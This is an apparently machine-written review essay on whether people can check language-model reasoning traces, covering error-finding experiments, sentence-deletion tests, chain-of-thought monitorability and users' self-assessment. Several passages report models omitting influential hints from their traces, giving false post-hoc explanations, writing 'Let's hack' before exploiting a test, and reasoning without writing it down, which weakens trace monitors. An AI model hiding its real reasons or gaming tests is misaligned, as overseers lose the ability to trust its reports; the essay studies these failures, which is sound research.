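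Plan-and-Solve narrowly won the vote for most helpful format, with 13 votes to 11 each for plain text and Least-to-Most, but people located only about half of the errors in it. Answers to the more specific questions give a better idea of what people liked about it.

Sixteen people said Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, compared with 4 for plain text. But 16 said wrong steps were easiest to detect in plain text, and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. Participants evidently had some idea of which format helped them find errors, even though it wasn't the one they felt most confident with or found most helpful overall. A plan tells the reader what is coming and why, which can be reassuring even if a later calculation is wrong.

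People judged Least-to-Most less accurately. It received the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for plain text) and for encouraging critical evaluation (16, against 6). With plain text, people located errors at least as well and raised fewer false alarms, although both differences could be due to chance.

Participants also rated how far they would rely on the reasoning for a real decision. Plain text scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for Plan-and-Solve. Lim and colleagues count this as an advantage for plain text in trust calibration, but calibration means trusting right answers more than wrong ones. They planted errors only in the problems for the error task, so these ratings can't show whether people would have trusted a flawed solution less.

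In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the displays with higher ratings mostly had better results too. Plain text had the lowest ratings and the worst results, and the graph had the highest ratings for understanding and satisfaction. But pseudo-code was rated highest for engagement, and stepped text was rated highest for how much students would like to use it to study mathematics. Each student rated only the display they had used, so the ratings are not direct comparisons.

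### Why structure helped in one study but not the other

The graph in one study and the plan in the other both add structure to a solution, but at different stages. Zhou and colleagues changed how a finished solution was displayed, so every reader had the same steps and the same error to find. In the bathroom problem, a graph would link the 120 inches in step 2 to the 12 feet in step 4, and a reader could check that connection without searching the text for the source of the number.

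Lim and colleagues changed how the model wrote the solution. A Plan-and-Solve version of the bathroom problem might list the measurements, describe the plan and then carry it out. The reader has more text to check, and the same quantity may appear in several places. A reader who notices a wrong length may name the line where it is used instead of the line where the error began. The researchers acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may explain some of their results.

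Both studies included plain step-by-step text, and people using it located 66.1% of the errors in one study and 95.5% in the other. The display was nominally the same, so the gap shows how much the rest of the design matters. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, because these have a clear location, while Zhou and colleagues also used missing steps and other errors that are harder to locate. Participants who saw six versions of one problem could also compare them. The 95.5% figure excludes anyone who did not name a step.

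A company that already has a model's reasoning could reasonably try displaying it as a graph. The evidence gives less support for prompting the model to write plans or subproblems to help users check its work. However, the evidence comes from solutions only a few steps long, and a long trace without headings might be harder to check than one with a plan.

### Errors of omission

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI model's reasoning about social situations. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of the situation, and the model's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. The model's reasoning either was sound, left out an important premise, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, but not where.

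They detected 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound versions. Given that false-alarm rate, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for omissions.

A reader can check a contradiction or an invented detail against another sentence or the picture, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have considered the missing premise too obvious to state. The low detection rate for omissions is still a concern, because they were the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning from six models with no planted errors.

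The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it contained words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it contained words like "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice flaws. But the tone figures evidently include sound reasoning too, because they average about 46%, while the figures for the three kinds of flawed reasoning average 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from participants reporting fewer errors in sound reasoning.

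### Natural errors and expert readers

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Someone chooses where to plant an error in an otherwise correct solution. A model may instead misread the problem at the start and then reason sensibly from the misreading, so that no single line looks wrong.

Even experts often disagree about where a natural error is. For *ProcessBench*, people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in solutions by language models from 2024 or before. They had a reference solution because many had hesitated without one. The first three experts all gave the same answer on 66.7% of flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and 47.8% of those in the hardest set, which included olympiad problems. These figures overstate agreement because Zheng and colleagues had discarded about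 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three out of five experts agreed on them.

The first three experts disagreed less about correct solutions, agreeing on 95.9% of those for GSM8K and 80.1% of those in the hardest set. Planting errors avoids most of this uncertainty because the researchers decide which step counts as wrong. This simplifies scoring but removes part of what makes real errors hard to find.

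Experts also need far more time than the students in the graph experiment, who spent about a minute on each solution. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent competition problems. The work, including several rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

Skilled readers still miss errors when they only have to judge a whole proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and two judges independently marked about a tenth of them. They agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are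 independent, then

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

The first term is the chance that both judges are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Solving for p gives about 5%. The true rate may be higher, because if one judge misses a subtle error, the other is more likely to miss it too, and they will then agree. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

### Longer traces

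The planted-error experiments on mathematics used solutions a few steps long. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) found that 13 full reasoning traces averaged 156 sentences each. They also surveyed nine experienced users about a flawed trace. Several found it too long and repetitive, and four said they could not follow conclusions back to premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

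The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws the connections between them, and tried it with 16 people. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace and found that the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but had not then reduced that digit. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. However, the study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not report how often people found the right step, so the ratings can't be compared with the results for planted errors.

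An error in a long trace is also weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. In the sample trace at the start, the model wrote 157, corrected it to 147 in the next words and still reached the correct answer, 21. A reader would be right to report 157 as an error but wrong to reject the answer because of it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most errors in the traces it examined were not used to derive the final answer. In a sample checked by hand, the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of cases and explicitly corrected the mistake in 33%.

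Someone checking a long trace therefore has to find an error and then work out whether the answer depends on it. A correct answer also does not establish that the steps are sound. In the hardest set in *ProcessBench*, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained an error in the working, although the models that wrote them are now old.

### Easy problems and warned readers

The students in the graph experiment checked problems meant for children aged about 8 to 14. They could have solved these problems themselves, probably in not much more time than they spent checking, yet those who saw plain text missed 18% to 29% of the errors. If explanations help by saving people the effort of solving a problem themselves, they have the least to offer on problems like these. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice of problems by comparing participants to programmers who review someone else's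 code. The comparison doesn't fit many chatbot users, because reviewers usually understand the code, while many people ask a chatbot about things they don't understand.

Researchers also told participants to look for errors, and included many of them. In everyday use, most answers from a good AI system are right, and nobody asks the user to name a faulty step. People tend to be more likely to miss things that rarely appear, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage. A user who has read fifty sound explanations may check the next one less carefully than a student who has just found errors in eight out of nine.

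The localization rates therefore describe people who have already chosen to check the steps. If half of an app's users opened the steps and read them closely, and two-thirds of those readers found the error, two-thirds of all users would still miss it.

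## Tests of whether readers can tell which steps the model used

Readers can find the wrong line in a solution without knowing how the model worked, but they need to know that to judge which lines it relied on. Researchers can identify these lines by altering the reasoning and running the model again. They can then ask people to predict the result of each change.

### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this with two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They chose a target sentence in a reasoning trace and deleted one earlier sentence. They left the question and all the other sentences in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence. In symbols, the target depends on an earlier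 sentence c if

M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c)

Here q is the question, S is every sentence before the target, and M gives the next sentence the model writes. The sign ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The test does not work for the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write the deleted sentence again.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Levy and colleagues switched this randomness off, so any change must come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest. They checked 200 of the sentences by hand and agreed with all the ratings.

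The traces were for 15 GSM8K problems, all of which the models solved. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total (540). The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick the earlier sentence that would change it if deleted:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
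- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres. Without B, the model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres, because it can take the number from the question. Without C, it writes a sentence that begins "So first, maybe I should find". Participants saw that beginning as a hint.

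### Scores close to chance

Eighty people answered 50 of these questions. All had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. On average they got 29.0% right, while guessing would have given 25%. The margin of error is about 2 points, so they probably did a little better than guessing. The highest score was 48% and the lowest 12%.

Neither the time people spent nor their background made a detectable difference to accuracy. People spent a median of 44 seconds on a question, and slower answers were no more accurate. Those with a background in science or engineering averaged 28%, compared with 30% for the others. People who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29%, compared with 30% for those who did not, but the second group had only 12 people.

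Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's text (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). Guessing would rarely produce a score that far below 25%, so something in Qwen's text must have drawn people to the wrong sentences. The overall average of 29% combines one set of questions that people could partly answer with another that misled them. Each set had only about 25 questions, so some of the difference may come from the sentences chosen rather than the models.

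Pooling the participants' answers did not help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives the figure as 42%, but that would be 10.5 questions, so if the count of 25 is correct, the figure must be 40%. Random guessing would get 10 or more of 25 right about 7% of the time, so even the popular answers were not clearly better than chance.

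Levy and colleagues conclude that readers build a story about how the model used its text, and that this story does not match what the model did. They recommend investigating reasoning text like any other output of a computation instead of taking it at face value.

### What the deletion test measures

Some of the published questions suggest that nobody could have predicted the correct answer by following the reasoning. In one, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model works out a total of $64 and then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the first one in the trace, "Okay, let's see," but most participants chose the calculation of the discounted price. Without the opening, the model still calculates $64 but states the total without pausing to double-check.

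In another question, the model has to find 25% of 16 students and writes "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." When the researchers deleted an earlier sentence announcing the calculation, the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" instead. Both calculations lead to 4, but the researchers counted this as a change of meaning. Most participants answered correctly, so not every question of this kind misled them.

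Switching off the randomness may also exaggerate some dependencies. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 41% and another 40%. With no randomness, it always writes the first. If deleting "Okay, let's see" changes the probabilities to 40% and 41%, the model always writes the second, and the test counts this as a dependence even though the probabilities barely changed. Running the model many times with the randomness on would show how much they had shifted.

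The test can also miss dependencies. If a fact appears twice, the model can use one copy when the other is deleted, so deleting them one at a time makes both look unused. In the sprint problem, the 60 metres appears in the question and again in sentence B. The model may well have taken the number from B when B was there and from the question when it was not. Someone who chose B could therefore be right in the everyday sense of "used" and still get no mark, because the test measures only whether the model needed that sentence.

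The problems were also easy. Levy and colleagues chose them so that participants could follow the mathematics, and they expect similar results on other material. But harder problems might give different results. A model that can solve a problem with very little working depends less on any particular sentence. In a harder problem, a sentence that records a difficult intermediate result might affect the model's answer more and be easier for readers to spot.

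These objections limit what we can conclude from the 29% score about how well people understand the way a model solved a problem. The experiment is better evidence that readers can't predict how a small edit will change what the model writes next. That matters for displays like Schröppel's, where a user comments on one step and the model rewrites what follows. For example, a user may correct a number and find that the model has also stopped checking its work.

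### Choosing the critical step

A smaller study seems to point the other way. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, developed a training method that looks for the "critical step" in a model's reasoning and gives the model extra practice from that point. A step here is a passage between line breaks. To find the critical one, the method has the model finish the problem several times from each step and records how often it reaches the right answer. Each step then gets a score, called its advantage:

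advantage of step i = chance of a right answer after step i − chance of a right answer after step i − 1

If one of four attempts succeeds from step 2 and all four succeed from step 3, the advantage of step 3 is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The critical step is the one with the largest advantage. Most of the paper uses four attempts per step, which gives rough estimates because each estimated chance can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

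Yu and colleagues showed 50 college students five problems, each with a model's reasoning, and asked which of four steps was most critical for the final answer. One was the step selected by the method, and the other three were picked at random. The shares of students who chose the method's step were 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56%, an average of 66%.

The students were answering a different question from the participants in the deletion test. A step that greatly raises the chance of a right answer often settles a difficulty in the problem, so a student can recognize it by thinking about the problem, without knowing how language models behave. Predicting what a model will write after losing the words "Okay, let's see" does require that knowledge. The students' task may also have been easier because the three random steps among their options could include plainly unimportant remarks, which they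 could rule out. In the deletion test, such a remark could be the correct answer.

Yu and colleagues also used the students' choices to check their method, taking agreement as a sign that it worked. Limiting the students to four options may have made agreement look stronger, since people in Lim and colleagues' study, who could name any step as the key one, agreed with each other only weakly. Five problems are also too few to show how well students would do on others.

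Still, the advantage score is a causal measure, because it records what happens when the model continues from a given piece of text. The two studies are compatible if people can often tell which step makes a solution succeed but not which sentence influences the next sentence. Researchers could test this directly by deleting whole steps, running the model many times and asking people which deletion would most often change the final answer.

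### Influences missing from the trace

Both studies asked about steps written in the trace, but a model's answer may also depend on something that its trace never includes. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note saying that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the note and C with it, the note evidently changed the answer, and a faithful trace would include it.

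*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so readers can't assume that a longer trace is more complete.

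Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models with public weights. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% for notes about what the user believed. Some of the differences between studies may come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

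Most commercial products also don't show users the trace. Young searched the text for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. So someone who reads only the answer will usually not find out what swayed the model, even when the trace mentions it. A summary of the trace might keep the mention or drop it.

There is also evidence of this problem without planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model answers two contradictory questions the same way. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube and when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, with reasoning to support each answer. Something other than the stated reasons must be producing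 the "yes". Reasoning models did better than other models, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

A reader has little chance of noticing an unmentioned influence in a single trace, because it is an omission. People in Park and colleagues' experiment found omissions the hardest kind of flaw to detect, even though the missing item was a premise that a reader could have thought of.

### Asking the model why

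Users can ask a model to explain an answer that looks odd. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far users can trust such explanations. They inserted text into the model's reasoning so that they would know one cause of its answer.

They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 requests, one item nearly always appeared in the answer, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence containing an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (propagandists had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

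| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item still listed, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item still listed, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item still listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason acknowledged | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason acknowledged | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that the content of a trace can strongly affect the answer. However, a direct order to leave Einstein out is easy for a model to follow, and an ordinary step in a calculation may have less effect.

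The last two rows concern post-hoc explanations. These usually gave a respectable reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields, instead of the inserted one. Someone who had read only the list and the explanation would have had no grounds to doubt the explanation.

The figures for plausible reasons may be too low. The paper says at one point that the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but it reports as many replies as there were lists. If they asked every time, the question made no sense for lists that included Einstein. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the lists with a plausible reason. If none of the replies for those lists counted as an acknowledgement, excluding them would raise its acknowledgement rate from 35.3% to about 63% (35.3 ÷ 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the main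 finding holds.

Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the real reason. Their evidence is that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations partly resembled a pattern associated with flattery. The correlation was 0.56 at most, and they examined only this model, the smallest of the three. Whether or not "concealing" is the right word, a user who asks "why not?" should expect an unreliable account.

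### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, whose research group also ran the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, argues that people should stop treating this text as a record of thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that models solve more problems when they write this text first, but deny that this shows the text means what it appears to mean. Training usually rewards a model for correct answers, whatever the text contains, and a phrase like "aha!" may appear because people write it in similar places.

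Their most striking evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included logs of the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had considered. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program could check whether a model's log was valid and led to the path it gave. The validity of the log was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with logs from different mazes. These models found correct paths about as often as the first models, or more often. Performance dropped only when the training mixed correct and swapped logs. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the logs may matter more than their meaning.

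They also trained smaller models on different kinds of trace. The long, wandering traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the hardest to understand. When DeepSeek retrained an early version of R1 to make its traces more readable by not mixing English and Chinese, the model became less accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers train traces purely for accuracy, even if the result no longer looked like language. In their view, users who need to trust an answer should check the answer itself or have another program check it.

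The maze experiments prove that a model can benefit from text that makes no sense as an account of the problem, but not that larger models use ordinary reasoning text this way. The experiment by Hao and colleagues shows that the content can matter a great deal. In the exam-problem study, people accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers with the trace as without it, although Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study as evidence that traces make users more likely to accept wrong answers.

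### The case for reading imperfect traces

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, agree that traces are incomplete but argue they are still worth reading. The paper has 41 authors, many from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They focus mainly on monitors, automated systems that read a model's trace for signs of misbehaviour.

Their first argument is that models must write down some of their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Most leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an earlier one unless the model writes it out as text and reads it back in, so the model has to write part of any long chain of dependent steps in the trace. Their second argument is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because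 training could remove the tendency.

Researchers have found traces in which a model wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A user who read the second sentence would know to step in, even if the trace left out many other steps. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, especially on a task that the model could do without writing anything down.

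The deletion test used GSM8K problems, which are easy for DeepSeek-R1, so the first part of the argument hardly applies to them. Problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning would better test whether people can follow a trace the model needs.

The two groups disagree most sharply about training. Kambhampati and colleagues think making traces readable is wasteful and encourages misplaced trust, while Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider readability when they decide how to train and release models. Neither group gives users a reason to accept an answer because its trace is convincing.

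Recent models have weakened the case for relying on traces. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting text can also solve more problems without written reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as capabilities improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

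Developers may be able to slow this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for monitorability made their behaviour easier to predict from their traces. The paper distinguishes three ways reading a trace can fail: the trace may lack the information, it may present it in a form that is hard to understand, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The hint experiments found the first kind of failure, which better layout or more skilled readers cannot fix.

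Another approach is to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that do this. If such a monitor described the activity in words, someone would have to test whether the description was faithful, as with any other explanation.

### Which needs depend on faithfulness

As Fok and Weld argued, a person who wants to check a single answer usually doesn't need a faithful explanation. An unfaithful explanation may even be better if the model guessed the correct answer and then found a sound reason for it.

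An explanation doesn't have to be faithful for a student to learn from it, either. If the model recalled 21 from its training data, explaining the Euclidean algorithm is still more useful to a student than truthfully reporting that the model recalled the answer.

A trace only partly helps users correct wrong assumptions. The owner of the washing machine can correct the chatbot about the warranty without knowing whether the mistake affected the advice, and at worst has sent an unnecessary message. But the model may also have made wrong assumptions that don't appear in the trace.

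Some people need to know what produced the answer. A customer contesting a refused contract gains little from a sound argument for refusal that played no part in the decision. An employer deciding whether to let a model sort a thousand job applications has to know whether names or ages affect its choices, and one well-argued recommendation doesn't show that. A believable but false reason could be worse than none for a safety team investigating why an agent deleted a file.

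For these people, as for the customer with the old unpaid bill, the most dependable test is to run the model again with something changed. The employer can submit the same application under different names, and chatbot users can start a new conversation with one fact changed. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, they need to try each version several times before they can conclude much from a difference.

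## Experiments on users' own reasoning and self-assessment

People can learn something about a model by rerunning it with one fact changed, but this does not make them better at solving the problem themselves. Reading the model's reasoning might, because it sets out a method they could learn, but it might also only make them feel they have understood. To distinguish the two, researchers compare how well people do with how well they think they have done. A stricter test is to see how well people do after the AI is taken away.

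### Ten law-school problems

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Explaining Too Much?* with 559 people in the United States. Each person worked through ten logical reasoning problems of the kind used in the US law-school admission test, with an AI chat window alongside. Participants had to send the AI at least one message per problem but chose their own answers. The researchers chose problems so that the AI alone got 5 of the 10 right, which means someone who always copied it would score about 5.

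One group saw only the AI's answer. Another read the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers promised them 40 pence for an exact estimate.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
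| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

People with the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems than people with the answer alone (p < 0.001). People with the summary solved 0.07 fewer, which was not a detectable difference. The margin of error was about 0.3, so any benefit from the summary was probably less than a quarter of a problem. Yet people who saw either form of reasoning trusted the AI more and found it more interesting to use.

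All three groups overestimated their scores. Their estimates were almost the same (p = 0.56), but the full-trace group overestimated most because its members solved fewer problems and did not notice. The traces raised people's opinion of the AI, but there is little sign in these estimates that they also inflated people's confidence in their own performance, as Fernandes and colleagues conclude they did.

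Within each group, people's estimates were also a poor guide to their scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. Participants who said they usually plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than the others did (a correlation of 0.18).

### Confidence and the Brier score

After each problem, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say how confident they were in their answer. The Brier score compares such ratings with the results:

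Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Here confidence is the slider value divided by 100, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% confident gets (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, when right and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, when wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who is 50% confident gets 0.25 whether right or wrong.

All three groups scored worse than 0.25 on average, so people would have done better on this measure by leaving the slider in the middle. But the ends of the slider were labelled "unsure" and "certain", so a person who set it to 80 may not have meant an 80% chance of being right.

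The full-trace group had the worst Brier score, mostly because its members solved fewer problems. A person who is 80% confident in every answer would score 0.269 with 6.18 right answers out of 10, and 0.312 with 5.46. This gap of 0.043 accounts for most of the 0.053 difference between the full-trace and answer-only groups.

The researchers also measured whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On this measure (area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance), people scored 0.59 with the answer alone, 0.56 with the trace and 0.59 with the summary, and the groups did not differ significantly. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at judging them.

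### A different model and an extra button

The lower scores in the full-trace group cannot be attributed to the trace alone, because that group used a different AI model. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used it for the answer-only and summary groups and gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models. They kept only problems on which both models scored 5. However, participants could also ask the model further questions during the experiment, and the smaller model may have given less helpful replies or been harder to follow.

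The button is a second difference. Fernandes and colleagues included it so that people would read the trace and think before they saw the answer, and they argue that this should, if anything, have raised scores. But the button might also have lowered scores, because anyone who didn't press it had to work out the model's answer from a long text. A cleaner experiment would show one group a model's traces and another group summaries of those same traces, and have both groups or neither press a button.

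The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids both problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. It also better matches what commercial products show. The summary increased trust but did not improve performance, which is the best-supported result in the study. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the scores whether people reasoned better or worse than they would have alone.

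*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another experiment with law-school questions, found that explanations did help. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers when they saw an explanation written by a language model, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because the published statistics imply only about 80 to 90 participants across four groups. Still, the improvement on both right and wrong answers is hard to explain as persuasion. The explanation was on the screen throughout, though, and people may be able to follow an argument in front of them without being able to produce a similar one later.

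### Following the reasoning or comparing it

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly accepted its answers, including one who wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem, and 21% worked out an answer themselves and then compared it with the model's reasoning. About 10% found the trace a burden, including one who asked the model to "dumb it down".

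In the summary group, 28% had mostly taken the answers and 29% had compared them with their own. The researchers suggest that full traces encourage people to hand over more of the work, but the 7-point gap between 35% and 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Of these habits, only comparing requires people to reason independently. It also gives them a reason to look closely at particular steps, because a disagreement means that someone has made a mistake. Copying was a poor strategy with an AI that was right half the time, but copying a much better AI would earn a high score, which would be an even weaker measure of the person's own reasoning.

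### Explanations written to mislead

People who follow an explanation without comparing it with anything can end up believing something false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news headlines. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline, so one of the two explanations was always deceptive.

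A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. Wrong labels also reduced belief in true headlines, and explanations reduced it further.

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional, but a simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change the ratings. Someone who doubts a false headline and rates it 2 can lower that rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can raise it by 3 after a deceptive one.

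Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the headline's label would not follow even if the explanation were true. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned umbrellas. "This is true because the council voted for a ban last week" is a valid argument from a false premise. "This is true because umbrellas injure people every year" is invalid, since umbrellas could injure people in a city that allows them.

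For false headlines, invalid explanations persuaded people less than valid ones, leaving belief about 0.35 points lower (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some readers noticed the missing connection, but the results for true headlines do not support that reading. Readers who saw through an invalid argument against a true headline should have believed the headline more. The published estimate points towards less belief, though it is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Invalid explanations may have made people more doubtful of any headline they accompanied.

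When people saw deceptive explanations, those who rated their own knowledge of the topic higher believed false headlines slightly more. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence was the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

The explanations were short and had been selected by the researchers for quality, so the results may not apply to a long reasoning trace with visible backtracking. The experiment measured what people believed about particular headlines and did not test whether they became better at judging the next one without help. The researchers propose teaching people to recognize invalid arguments, or having the AI ask questions instead of giving reasons.

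### Correct advice with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, did test people after the AI was gone. They studied the effects of correct advice with a wrong explanation, a case that users have little reason to notice. Their 160 participants classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first 6 alone, then 12 with or without AI support, then another 6 alone.

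The AI's advice was always correct. One group saw it with a correct explanation, and another saw it with an explanation based on features of the wrong style. For example, a picture of an Art Nouveau building could have the label "Art Nouveau" and an explanation that described Art Deco. At the end, participants wrote down what distinguished each style, and a language model graded their descriptions.

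| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during practice | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Correct afterwards, without AI | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change since the first test, in points | −2.9 | +13.8 | +13.7 | +11.2 |
| Score for written descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The paper's summary says that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. The evidence for this is weak. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower in the final test than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The two groups were also nearly 7 points apart before either saw an explanation, with first-test scores of about 52% for the wrong-explanation group and 59% for the other (calculated by subtracting each group's improvement from its final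 score). They then improved by similar amounts.

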